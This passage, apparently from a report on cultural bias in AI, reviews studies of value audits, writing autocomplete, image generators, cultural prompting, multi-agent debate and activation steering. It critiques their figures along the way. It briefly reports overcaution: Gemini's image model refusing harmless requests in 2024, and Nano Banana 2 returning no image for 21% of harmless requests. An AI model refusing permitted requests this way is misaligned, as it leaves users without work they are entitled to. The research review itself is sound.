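| Germany | 3.5 | 4.2 | +0.7 |
| United States | 3.6 | 4.2 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.3 | 3.9 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.5 | 3.7 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 4.1 | 3.7 | −0.4 |

Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India, although the audit's abstract lists Nigeria and India as having the largest. Indian users received the least individualist advice. The models were more individualist than Americans, so they weren't simply reproducing American opinion.

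The survey values have serious problems. Japan's is exactly 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, which according to the audit means that the national average is at the very end of the scale. That could happen only if every Japanese respondent gave the most individualist answer possible. It seems more likely that the calculation stretched the scale so that the most individualist country scored 5, in which case a one-point gap has no fixed meaning. The audit may also use the wrong survey questions. It measures deference to authority with item Q71, but in the survey's standard questionnaire that number appears to belong to a question about confidence in the government.

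The Japanese result is therefore much weaker evidence of an outdated stereotype than it first appears. When a country's value is 5, the maximum, advice can't be more individualist than its people, and any lower score counts as too traditional. If the models' advice to Japanese users scored about the same on every dilemma, these four dilemmas would account for the whole reversal. The audit still found a reversal after excluding three dilemmas about marriage and gender, but two of the four remained in that analysis.

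The scores for the advice itself don't depend on the survey, and they suggest that the models encourage most people to put their own wishes first. One of the judging models also rated how much each answer stressed personal autonomy, and its averages for the three models ranged from about 4.4 to 4.6 out of 5. The American row in the table comes from English prompts that named no country, which scored 4.23. The identical prompts used for Nigeria scored 4.17. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score to about 3.8, so the models adjusted somewhat for the country when the prompt named it.

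These results don't show whether such advice harms anyone, because the dilemmas were invented and nobody followed the advice or said whether it was useful. A Nigerian woman who wants to keep her job may be glad that a chatbot doesn't repeat her in-laws' opinion. But someone who depends on relatives for housing or childcare could lose that support by following advice that suits a person with savings and their own flat. To judge the harm, researchers would have to check whether the models mentioned such consequences, and preferably find out what happened to people afterwards. Native speakers would also have to check the scoring, because the two judging models' scores correlated only moderately (0.575) and both models may share the bias they were supposed to detect.

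### Writing with suggestions

The strongest evidence that cultural bias changes what people do comes from a controlled experiment. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a request to their boss for leave. Randomly chosen participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o in grey as they typed and could accept them by pressing a key.

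GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first for a favourite food, and Christmas first for a festival. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first public figure it suggested. The suggestions became more Indian once the writer had typed enough to make the subject clear.

Indians and Americans wrote more alike when they had AI suggestions. The average similarity between their texts on the same subject rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. To find out which group's writing had changed more, the researchers compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who didn't, and Americans who had suggestions with Indians who didn't. Suggestions brought the Indians closer to the Americans' natural style more than they brought the Americans closer to the Indians', though both effects were small.

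The researchers also trained a simple program to guess whether the writer was Indian or American. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them. For emails requesting leave, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. These emails don't mention food or festivals, so the drop suggests that the Indian and American writing had become more similar in style as well as in subject. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because suggestions didn't significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian texts.

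Some of the texts show the detail that was lost. One person writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks, but much of the text was about family gatherings, new clothes and gifts, and would fit many other festivals. An Indian writing without suggestions described cooking biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. One writing with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices", as a restaurant might when describing biryani to someone who had never eaten it.

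It is less clear that the suggestions changed people's choice of subject, because the differences were small and could easily be due to chance. Three Indians who had suggestions wrote about sushi, compared with none of those who didn't. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions (13 of 24 people) and 44% with them (16 of 36). The share who chose Christmas was 12.5% without suggestions and 13.9% with them.

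The evidence that Americans gained more from the suggestions is also weaker than the experiment's abstract implies. With suggestions, Indians finished 35% faster and Americans 30% faster, and the time saved did not differ significantly between the groups. Americans did better only on a measure that divides a person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. This measure penalizes slow typists whether or not the suggestions help them. Indians did edit suggestions in slightly more of their texts (63.5%, against 59.4% for Americans), which could be a small quality-of-service harm.

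The main result deserves more confidence because the researchers assigned the suggestions at random. However, the test overstates the result's statistical significance by treating nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent when they come from only 118 people. The Indian participants were mostly graduates who already worked on an English-language website. People who write less English might rely on suggestions more, or might ignore them because they seem foreign. The experiment did not test whether anyone's writing stayed different after the suggestions stopped.

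An autocomplete tool also gives its user less control than a chatbot does. Someone who wants better suggestions about Diwali usually can't tell the model where they are from, and has to type until their text reveals it. In this experiment, Indian participants took about half of their final text from the suggestions.

### Images

Image generators have to show details that a writer can leave out, such as a person's skin colour. When Ghosh asked Stable Diffusion for an image of "a person", the sample images showed light-skinned faces, as did those for people from Europe and the United States. The images for people from Africa and Papua New Guinea showed dark-skinned faces. In this sample, Stable Diffusion's default person looked European or American.

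Ghosh also held five focus groups about images of Indian culture and identified two harms that he describes as new: exoticism and cultural misappropriation. Exoticism usually means presenting a culture through whatever outsiders find most striking. Misappropriation usually means taking something from a culture and using it in a way that ignores or distorts its meaning to the people it came from. Because an image can do either even when every object in it is accurate, a test that checks only whether a sari is depicted accurately would miss both harms. This is a good reason to ask people who know the culture.

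Focus groups can show that people find such images hurtful and why, but not how often an image generator produces them or how many Indians would agree. Ghosh used automated measurements for other questions, including how sexualised the images were. A program rated 50 images for each prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. "Woman from Venezuela" scored 0.77, "woman from India" 0.39 and "woman from the UK" 0.16. The program may itself be biased about bodies and clothing, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss.

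Caste affected the images too. Ghosh compared images of "Indian person, at work" with images of "Indian Adivasi person, at work". The Adivasis are India's indigenous peoples, most of whom the government classes as Scheduled Tribes. The similarity was only 0.46, where identical images would score 1. When the prompts didn't mention work, images of Vaishyas, traditionally a merchant caste, scored 0.71 against images of Indians in general. The two figures come from different prompts, so they can't be compared exactly, but the model's default images of Indian workers seem to leave out Adivasis. The caste images came from a version of Stable Diffusion released in 2022, and newer generators may do better.

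### Who pays more for the same mistake

The best-established harm is representational harm in outputs, which researchers have found in text, translation and images using several methods. In one fairly small experiment, biased suggestions also changed how people wrote. Users' own accounts are convincing evidence that moderation fails in some languages. The claim that people are denied jobs, loans or benefits because of cultural bias is still mostly an inference, because none of these studies followed applicants to see who was turned down. Ghosh's review of ten years of research found that work on AI's harms to marginalised groups has concentrated on only some of those groups, so a lack of evidence about the others may just mean that researchers haven't studied them.

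Even where researchers can count mistakes, the same number can harm one group more than another. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 50 posts in each of two languages. Speakers of the first can read the rules and appeal in their own language, and they get 40 posts back. The platform hasn't translated its rules into the second language, whose speakers get only 5 back. One group permanently loses 10 posts and the other loses 45. According to Elswah and colleagues, platforms often fail to translate their policies. Users in the Maghreb can sometimes turn to local organisations with contacts inside the companies, but people in many other countries have no such help.

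People who speak a second language can sometimes avoid a system's mistakes by switching to that language. A Quechua speaker who also knows Spanish can do this, but someone who speaks only Quechua can't. Switching also wouldn't help a musician who wants to share Quechua with the world.

The harm also depends on what a mistake means to the person affected. If ChatGPT had added "Sharma" to an application from a Brahmin named Iyer, the applicant would have been irritated but could have corrected the error and forgotten it. Singha could correct it too, but ChatGPT had replaced a name he had spent years learning to be confident about.

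## Can instructions to a deployed model correct it?

Cultural prompting means telling a model in its instructions which country or culture to answer for. For example, a bank in Nairobi whose chatbot gives American advice about lending money to relatives can add "Our customers live in Kenya" to the chatbot's standing instructions. People usually try this repair first because it takes effect at once, requires no new data or access to the model's weights, and is easy to undo if the answers get worse. It is also one of the few repairs open to ordinary users.

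### Naming a country

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, the study that placed GPT's default values near those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, also tested cultural prompting. The researchers told five versions of GPT to answer ten survey questions as an average person born and living in a given country, and did this for 107 countries and territories. They placed the answers on a map of world values and measured the distance between the model and the country's real population,

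d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²],

where x runs from survival to self-expression values and y from traditional to secular ones.

Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. It brought the answers closer to the real ones for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4 Turbo. For the rest, it made no difference or made the match worse. The changes for individual countries could be very large, as these distances for GPT-4o show:

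| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

GPT-4o's default answers were already almost identical to Finland's, so nearly any change would have moved them further away. That doesn't explain the result for Taiwan, where the model's answers started far from the country's and ended up further away. The percentage of countries for which a model improved is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. GPT-3 improved for 80% of countries, a larger share than GPT-4o, but its average distance fell by only 0.28, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o.

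Those models date from 2020 to 2024, but studies of newer ones have found similarly mixed results. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), cultural prompting brought seven of eight models closer overall to the six countries tested. The United States had the best match both before and after prompting. *Whose Norms?* found that giving models a national persona slightly improved their match with people in India and the United States, but tended to worsen it for Britain and South Africa. Changing the format of the prompt didn't alter this conclusion. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for better wordings, but some countries remained difficult for some models.

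How a prompt mentions the country also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared telling a model the user's country, telling it to play someone from that country, and asking it to forecast how people there would answer. Forecasting moved the answers towards real survey results most consistently. The weaker effect of mentioning the user's country isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who says they live in Egypt hasn't asked for the average Egyptian's opinion.

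### Everyday choices in twelve cultures

*DiSCo*, published in September 2026, tested cultural prompting on ordinary habits. It used 304 questions about food, family and leisure, each with four possible answers from four different cultures. For breakfast, the options were eggs (from the United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (Britain). The labels in brackets were hidden from the model, which had to pick one option without explaining its choice. There were twelve cultures in all, and the researchers put every question to six models with four levels of context:

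1. No context, which shows the model's cultural default.
2. The user's location, such as West Java.
3. The location, plus an instruction that the user wants a familiar and locally appropriate choice.
4. No location, but a short fact about each option, for example that porridge is a common breakfast in West Java.

When the prompt gave no context, the British and American options together made up about 35% of the models' choices, adjusted for how often each culture appeared, compared with 17% if all cultures had equal shares. The Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian options made up 3% each. When the prompt gave the user's location, the models picked the local option between 43% and 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With the extra instruction, they picked it between 50% and 66% of the time.

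The researchers then compared four well-documented cultures (Britain, the United States, South Korea and China) with three poorly documented ones (Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and the Indian state of Assam). They report that adding both the location and the extra instruction widened the gap between the two groups in all six models, and conclude that this kind of prompting may deepen inequity. A prompt can help both groups and still widen the gap between them. If local choices rise from 40% to 80% for one group and from 10% to 30% for the other, the gap grows from 30 percentage points to 50.

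The published figures don't show that this happened, because they seem to measure the gap on two different scales. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reported gap is 0.110 without context and 0.180 with the location and instruction. The 0.110 is a difference in shares of the model's choices, which add up to 1 across all twelve cultures. The 0.180 appears to be a difference in success rates, or how often the model picks the local option for a user from that culture. Claude's average success rate was 64%, so if 0.180 were a difference in shares, the two groups' success rates would differ by about 138 percentage points, which is impossible.

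The two figures are on different scales. Each question offers only four of the twelve cultures, so on average the model picks a culture's option 25% of the times it appears, but that culture's share of all picks is only 8.3%. Multiplying a culture's share by three therefore gives roughly how often the model picks its option when it is available. On that scale, Claude's gap without context is about 0.33, and prompting narrows it to 0.18.

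The averages for all six models show the same thing. The middle column and the 65% are worked out from the published results.

| | Share of choices, no context | Chosen when available, no context | Chosen for a local user, with location and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four well-documented cultures | 13.7% | about 41% | about 65% |
| Three poorly documented cultures | 3.6% | about 11% | about 48% |
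| Gap | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

Prompting probably narrowed the gap, but it remained large. Even with the fullest instructions, the models picked the local option for a user in Northern Nigeria only 41% of the time.

Adding facts about the options to the prompt had almost no effect, and the British and American shares still came to about 36%. The researchers take this as evidence that the preference is too entrenched for facts to shift. But the prompts with facts didn't say where the user was, so they gave no basis for favouring West Java over Britain. A better test would include both the location and the facts.

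Several of the six models were small, including GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma 3n E4B and Qwen3 8B. The two that followed the location best, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, were among the larger ones, so today's leading models may well do better. The default share of 35% counts as bias only if every culture should be chosen equally often, as the researchers assume. The options also aren't exclusive to one culture. Many people in Britain eat porridge or eggs for breakfast, but a model that chose either for a British user would be marked wrong.

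### Google's correction for diversity

A developer can also build a correction into its product, so that users get it without asking. Google did this with Gemini's image generator, but had to withdraw part of the generator in February 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that about three weeks after Google launched a feature for creating images of people, the feature was producing historically false pictures, including some of racially diverse Nazis.

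Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Because Google has users all over the world, it had tuned the feature to show a range of people when asked for football players or someone walking a dog. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan didn't explain how the tuning worked. It could have been hidden text added to each request, further training or both. Google's cofounder Sergey Brin mainly blamed a lack of thorough testing.

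Google's aim was reasonable. When a user asks for "a doctor" without specifying ethnicity, the generator has to choose one. But the historical setting largely determines what German soldiers in 1943 should look like, so the same correction makes that picture false. The correction has to depend on the request, and users who can't see it can't switch it off when it goes wrong.

Later that year, Google began letting Gemini generate images of people again with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers who used English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements and better testing, and advises anyone unhappy with an image to tell Gemini what to change, which leaves some of the correction to the user.

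OpenAI has since tested its image generators for both kinds of mistake. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that 90% of the people the older DALL·E 3 drew for open requests such as "a doctor" looked white, compared with 67% for GPT-4o's image generator. For requests such as "the founding fathers", where variety would be wrong, the share of images with the expected features rose from 92% to 97%. A developer can therefore make the default more varied without repeating Google's mistake, at least on its own tests. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement came from instructions rather than training.

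### How image generators behave now

Independent audits of newer image generators are less encouraging. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) made 3,200 images in January 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, using phrases such as "a person" and "someone". Face-analysis software classified 96% of the people as white, and none of the 1,600 people in the Gemini images as Black.

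This doesn't prove that OpenAI's generators got worse after 2025, because the two tests used different requests and different ways of classifying faces. Balestrio also reached the models through the companies' APIs, which may bypass corrections built into the consumer apps. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same figures for each new model. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a more recent generator, has detailed results on sexual, violent and hateful images and none on the mix of races or nationalities among the people the generator draws.

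If a model's default output is wrong, the user can ask for something else. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 1,831 scenes linked to known stereotypes. For each scene, they wrote one prompt that left the relevant characteristic open, one that requested the stereotype, and one that requested its opposite. When the prompt left the characteristic open, the image generator Qwen-Image drew the stereotype 52% of the time and the opposite 5% of the time. Because the researchers kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype, the 52% is not typical of ordinary requests.

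In the scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time. Requests for the opposite succeeded only 54% of the time, and 31% of the images made for those requests showed the stereotype anyway. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every sample. An older generator, Stable Diffusion 3, had a similar problem. Across all the scenes, Qwen-Image fulfilled 72% of requests for the stereotype and 48% of requests for the opposite, so users who want to avoid a stereotype can't rely on asking for something else.

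Dai and colleagues didn't repeat this part of the test on the leading commercial generators, which may follow such requests better, but they did test the defaults of two of them. GPT Image 2 had the highest average stereotype score of the four generators, at 3.5 out of 5. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored slightly lower, at 3.2, but returned no image for 21% of the requests, most of which concerned race, religion or profession. Refusing harmless requests was one of the faults Google had promised to fix in 2024.

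The researchers also tried automatic corrections, including a program that rewrote the request before it reached the generator. The best versions raised a combined score for low bias and accuracy by up to 9.5 points when the program was given the stereotype that the scene evoked, but by at most 2.9 points when it had to look up the stereotype itself. Like Google's tuning, the rewriting depended on identifying the right correction for each request.

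Even when an image generator draws the group the user asked for, it may portray that group less favorably than others. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 image generators for people of particular races and nationalities, without mentioning their looks. They scored the faces with programs trained to predict human ratings of attractiveness. With every generator, faces from "White" prompts scored higher on average than faces from "Black" or "Nigerian" prompts on both main measures.

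Such programs could themselves favour white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. On one measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated images. On the other, it was 0.38 in the photographs and 0.74 in the generated images. The generators therefore seem to add to the gap. A prompt that asks for a Nigerian woman produces an image of one, but it doesn't stop the generator from drawing her less flatteringly than it would draw a white woman.

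### Having several cultures debate the answer

A more elaborate approach is to instruct several copies of a model to answer from different cultural perspectives and then combine their answers. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, gave five copies of a model detailed identities: an urban planner in Amsterdam, a student from Guangzhou, a health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each copy answered the question, read the other four answers and revised its own to bring out what the answers had in common. A final copy then wrote a summary. The researchers tested this on 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese about food, festivals, manners and other customs.

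Other language models judged whether each answer favoured a particular culture. For English answers written by GPT-4o, the average share judged unbiased rose from 47.6% to 57.6%. But the judges disagreed enormously about the same answers:

| Judge | Plain answers judged unbiased | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 94% |
| Qwen-32B | 51% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 54% |
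| Llama 70B | 10% | 11% |
| GLM4 | 99% | 99% |
| Mistral | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 21% |

Scores from half of the judges showed almost no improvement or a decline. The largest improvement was in the scores from GPT-4o, which was judging its own writing. Tan and colleagues recognise that the judges are unreliable and instead propose a vote among judges with different cultural identities. By this method, the share of unbiased answers rose from 69% to 86%. But a vote can't correct errors that the judges share, and any tie involving "no bias" counts as "no bias".

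The method's results also vary with the number of debate rounds. A single judge rated 80% of the answers unbiased after two rounds, but only 53% after one and 64% after three. The plain answers scored 63% in what appears to be the same test, so two of the three versions offered little or no benefit. The researchers ran each test only once, so it is hard to tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

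Each question takes eleven calls to the model, because five copies answer twice and a sixth writes the summary. That might be worthwhile for a textbook chapter on wedding customs around the world, which ought to cover several cultures. It would be less helpful to a woman in Amman who wants to know what to cook for her in-laws, since she would get a compromise between five regions instead of a Jordanian answer. The five identities also leave out many people. The engineer in Chennai has a degree and a job but no stated caste, and the health worker in Nairobi represents all of Africa.

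The study found that switching languages is no substitute for cultural debate. When the researchers asked the questions in Chinese, 38% to 48% of the answers produced without the debate favoured East Asian culture, while 8% to 14% still favoured Western culture. Debate reduced the East Asian share to about 20%.

### Who has to write the instruction?

Users can correct a cultural default only if they know about it. Dhiraj Singha, the Dalit applicant ChatGPT gave the surname Sharma, had asked for help with his English and had no reason to add an instruction about caste. The Indians who wrote with GPT-4o's suggestions had nowhere to type an instruction. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* advises users outside the West to evaluate a model's output critically, but people often ask a chatbot about a subject because they don't know enough to judge the answer.

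Users who know about the problem have to do extra work to get a suitable answer. An American can ask how to refuse a relative's request for money and get an answer that roughly suits American life. A Nigerian has to explain where they live, and perhaps how their family shares money, then check whether the answer reflects this. The extra work is itself a quality-of-service harm, even if the answers end up equally good. Saving the information in the product's settings would reduce the work, but the company would then hold a permanent record of it.

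That record could be sensitive. Mentioning nationality may be harmless, but revealing caste, religion or ethnic group can expose someone to discrimination. A Dalit who wants advice that takes caste into account has to disclose their caste to a system that may associate Dalits with cleaning sewers. Disclosure can also produce a narrower answer. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash for Indian metaphors for death and told it to avoid clichés, but 17 out of 20 were about a clay pot breaking.

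Developers could have the model guess users' culture so that users don't have to state it. OpenAI says it eventually wants its image generator to fill in unspecified details to better suit the user's location. This would probably help many people in Lagos or Jakarta who now get American defaults. But location is the same imperfect proxy for culture that researchers use, and a Dalit and a Brahmin on the same street would get identical defaults. Users would need to be able to see the guess and change it.

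A company or public body that uses the model is often better placed to write the instruction, because it knows whom it serves and can test the effect. The bank in Nairobi could compare a few hundred answers with and without its sentence about Kenya, and have Kenyan staff judge them. Given the results for Finland and Taiwan, it shouldn't assume that the sentence helps. The bank also serves rich and poor people from many ethnic groups, and one sentence about Kenya doesn't describe how their circumstances differ.

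Many of the people a system affects cannot write prompts for it. A job applicant can't instruct the employer's screening tool, and a Tamil speaker can't instruct the filter that removes their posts. They depend on the organisation that runs the system to notice the error and describe it precisely. The city in the earlier example could tell its rent tool to count every relative an applicant supports because somebody had worked out which rule the tool was getting wrong. An instruction to treat all cultures fairly would have given the tool much less information, and general requests for variety had erratic effects on GPT-4 Turbo's stories about caste.

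## Is the missing cultural knowledge hidden in the model or absent from it?

A model can give wrong answers about a culture because it doesn't use information it has, or because it never had that information. GPT-4o had learned the colour of Japanese pumpkins but used that information only when the question mentioned Japan. If a crawler never reached the Lagos tailor's page or any page like it, however, a model trained on that crawl will have no information about the cloth, and rewording the question won't help.

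Whether the knowledge is hidden or absent largely determines what anyone can do after deployment. Users, companies and developers can draw out hidden knowledge with a better prompt or by adjusting the model's activations. Absent knowledge has to come from outside the model, through new training data or documents that the system adds to the question. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that prompting and further training change a model's answers without revealing whether the knowledge was hidden or absent.

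### What naming the country brings out

Veselovsky and colleagues, who reported the pumpkin example, measured how much knowledge stays hidden until the prompt names a country. They gave seven models questions with two possible answers, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. One question asked whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". In the implicit version, the question was in the local language and gave no other clue. In the explicit version, it was in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Russia". The explicit-implicit gap is the difference in accuracy:

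gap = accuracy with the country named − accuracy with only the language as a clue

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points in the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 to 22 in the 27-billion version, and from 37 to 20 between two sizes of Llama 3.1. The largest gap, 68 points, was for Bengali in Aya, a model built to be multilingual. A single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap even without a full sentence about the user.

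These figures probably overstate how much the models knew. The two versions differ in language as well as in the mention of a country, so some of Aya's 68 points may reflect poor Bengali. One of the two answers was also always American, so a model told "I live in Russia" could succeed by rejecting the American name, without knowing much about Russia. GPT-4o declined to guess on 64% of the questions about cities when it wasn't told the country, which is arguably better than assuming that the user is American.

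Naming the country could also make a model's stories less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts and measured how similar the stories were to one another. When the prompt named the country, the average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for the smaller Gemma 2, and another language model judged the stories to be more stereotyped. For GPT-4o, the rise from 0.317 to 0.324 was too small to distinguish from chance.

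### Steering vectors

Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for a way to get local answers without naming the country. They ran the smaller Gemma 2 on one prompt with a clue to the culture and one without, copied the activation from the first run into the second at a single layer, and checked whether the answer changed. The local answer became much more likely when they did this at roughly layers 23 to 30 of the model's 42. The same layers worked whether the clue was the language or the country's name, although the language had a weaker effect.

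A steering vector makes a similar change without needing a second prompt each time. It is a difference between two averages,

v = average activation with the country named − average activation without it,

and the engineer adds it to the activation h while the model is writing:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, though real ones have thousands. The activations average (2, 3) on a set of questions that name no country, and (3, 6) on the same questions with "I live in Turkey" in front, so v is the difference, (1, 3). A new question that names no country produces the activation (4, 1). Suppose also that the later layers produce the Turkish answer if the second number is larger than the first, and the American answer otherwise.

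| α | New activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (3, −2) | American |
| 0 | (4, 1) | American |
| 1 | (5, 4) | American |
| 2 | (6, 7) | Turkish |

At α = 20, the activation would be (24, 61), far from any the later layers received in training, so a real model would probably write nonsense. Steering also only makes the later layers more likely to produce an answer they have already learned, so it can't supply the Turkish answer if they never learned it.

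The results for the smaller Gemma 2 depended heavily on the kind of question. The table shows the share of answers that suited the local culture.

| Questions | No country named | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Written by o1-preview, an OpenAI model | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| From CulturalBench, an existing test | 75% | 77% | 86% |

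For cities, steering achieved about 65% of the improvement that came from naming the country, but for CulturalBench it achieved only about 16%. Recognising that a city is Turkish is easier than knowing how people in Turkey behave, so the success with cities is weak evidence about deeper cultural knowledge.

Steering worked better than naming the country when the model wrote stories. Turkish stories had an average similarity to one another of 0.396 with no country named, 0.411 with steering and 0.434 with the country named, so steering made them less uniform than naming the country did. A language model also judged the steered stories less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that steering does better because the vector enters at one late layer, while a sentence about Turkey affects the whole computation. They didn't ask anyone from the cultures concerned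 to read the stories.

One vector may work for several cultures. The researchers averaged the vectors for every culture except Russia's and applied the average to Russian prompts. The share of suitable answers rose from 55% to 69%, compared with 86% when the prompt named Russia. The combined vector may only push the model away from American answers, but it also helped in a test where every option came from a different country. A developer could use such a vector to fit answers to the prompt's language without asking users where they live, although this would treat everyone who speaks a language as sharing one culture.

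### Finding cultural features

An activation represents many concepts in the same numbers, so a steering vector can include concepts its maker didn't intend. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to convert an activation into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and to rebuild the activation from that list. Because few features are active at a time, each tends to correspond to something a person can recognise.

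Khanuja and colleagues used this technique to find features linked to 22 countries. They collected about 200 statements about each country's culture, half from a collection of sentences from the web and half written by GPT-4.1. They ran these through several small open models and ranked the features by mutual information,

I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))],

where A is how active a feature is and C is the country. The result is 0 if the feature behaves the same way for every country, and rises the more the feature reveals about which country a statement describes. One feature that ranked highly responds to olives and olive oil, and is shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

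To build a steering vector, the researchers averaged the selected features for one country, subtracted the average for the other 21, and converted the difference back into an activation. The vector is still a difference between averages, but the engineer can inspect which features it contains. In a separate study, *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) found that removing such features made models worse at cultural tasks in particular, and that steering along them changed the cultural knowledge in the output.

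Khanuja and colleagues also used the features to measure cultural defaults. When they gave Gemma 2 9B creative writing prompts that named no country, 33% of its texts came closest to the profile of the United States and 27% to that of the United Kingdom. An even split across the 22 countries would have given each 4.5%. Steering spread the texts much more evenly than naming the country did. But the researchers used the same features to steer the model and to measure the result, so this isn't independent evidence that the writing improved.

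Two language models compared steered texts with texts from prompts that said "I am from" a given country. For Gemma 2 9B, the steered text won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24%, with the rest tied. It won 53% and lost 17% on including less common cultural details. Steering combined with the country's name won 55% of the faithfulness comparisons against the name alone.

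The 48% figure should be treated with some caution. For each country, the researchers chose the weakest steering strength that beat the country prompt on the judges' cultural score while keeping the text fluent. They probably used the same writing prompts for this choice and for the final comparison, which would have biased the comparison in favour of steering. Unusual details may also be invented, and a judge that is itself a language model could fail to detect this.

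The gains varied by country. Steering won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand and lost 3, but won only 5 for Egypt and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5. Khanuja and colleagues infer that the model had relevant knowledge of countries like Thailand that it didn't normally use.

### The countries nobody tested

The web collection covers more than 240 countries and regions, but Khanuja and colleagues kept only those with at least 500 statements. The remaining list has separate entries for England, Scotland and the United Kingdom, but its only Latin American country is Mexico and its only African country is Egypt, which leaves out all of sub-Saharan Africa. The cut-off was a reasonable way to get enough material, but it also removed the places where knowledge is most likely to be absent. The finding that better elicitation helps therefore applies to cultures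 that the web already documents fairly well.

Their measure of defaults has the same limitation. It assigned every text to one of the 22 countries, which did not include Nigeria, so a story set convincingly in Lagos would have counted as British, Egyptian or as from another country on the list.

Measuring absent knowledge is harder than measuring hidden knowledge, because researchers first have to work out what knowledge a model should have. In *Culture Cartography*, Ziems, Held and colleagues address this by having members of a culture work with a language model. The model directs the search towards gaps in its knowledge, and the people steer it towards what matters in their culture. A list of questions written by outsiders could easily omit something like a tailor's cloth, and researchers would then miss that the model had never encountered it.

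### Suppressed or entangled?

Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model when it gives a wrong answer about a less documented culture. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, argue that the knowledge is usually there and gets lost at the last step. They took 27 roles from mythology, such as the sun god, in ten traditions including Greek, Finnish, Chinese and Mesopotamian. They then tested 18 open models in three ways:

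| Test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A simple classifier reads the model's activations and identifies the tradition a name belongs to | 79% |
| The model picks the right name from ten, one from each tradition | 67% |
| The model produces the name itself | 26% |

Guessing would give 10% on the first two. On average, the classifier identified the tradition but the model produced the wrong name in 65% of cases, which Chelombitko and colleagues call suppression. Both failed in only 18% of cases.

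The first test doesn't show that the model knew the answer, because the sentence it processed already contained the name. A person could guess from the spelling that Väinämöinen is Finnish without being able to name any figure in Finnish mythology. Spelling explains much of the result, since a program that used only letter patterns scored 60%. Spelling could also help a model pick from the list.

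The wrong answers also look more like ignorance than suppression. When a model failed all five wordings of a question, its answers agreed on their first word only 1.1% of the time. We would expect the same wrong name to recur if a dominant culture were crowding out the right one. Some answers marked wrong may also have been right. The answer key gives Thor as the supreme Norse sky god, although the researchers note that Odin is the chief one. A model that wrote "Odin" would apparently have been marked wrong, while a model choosing from the list of ten names didn't have that option.

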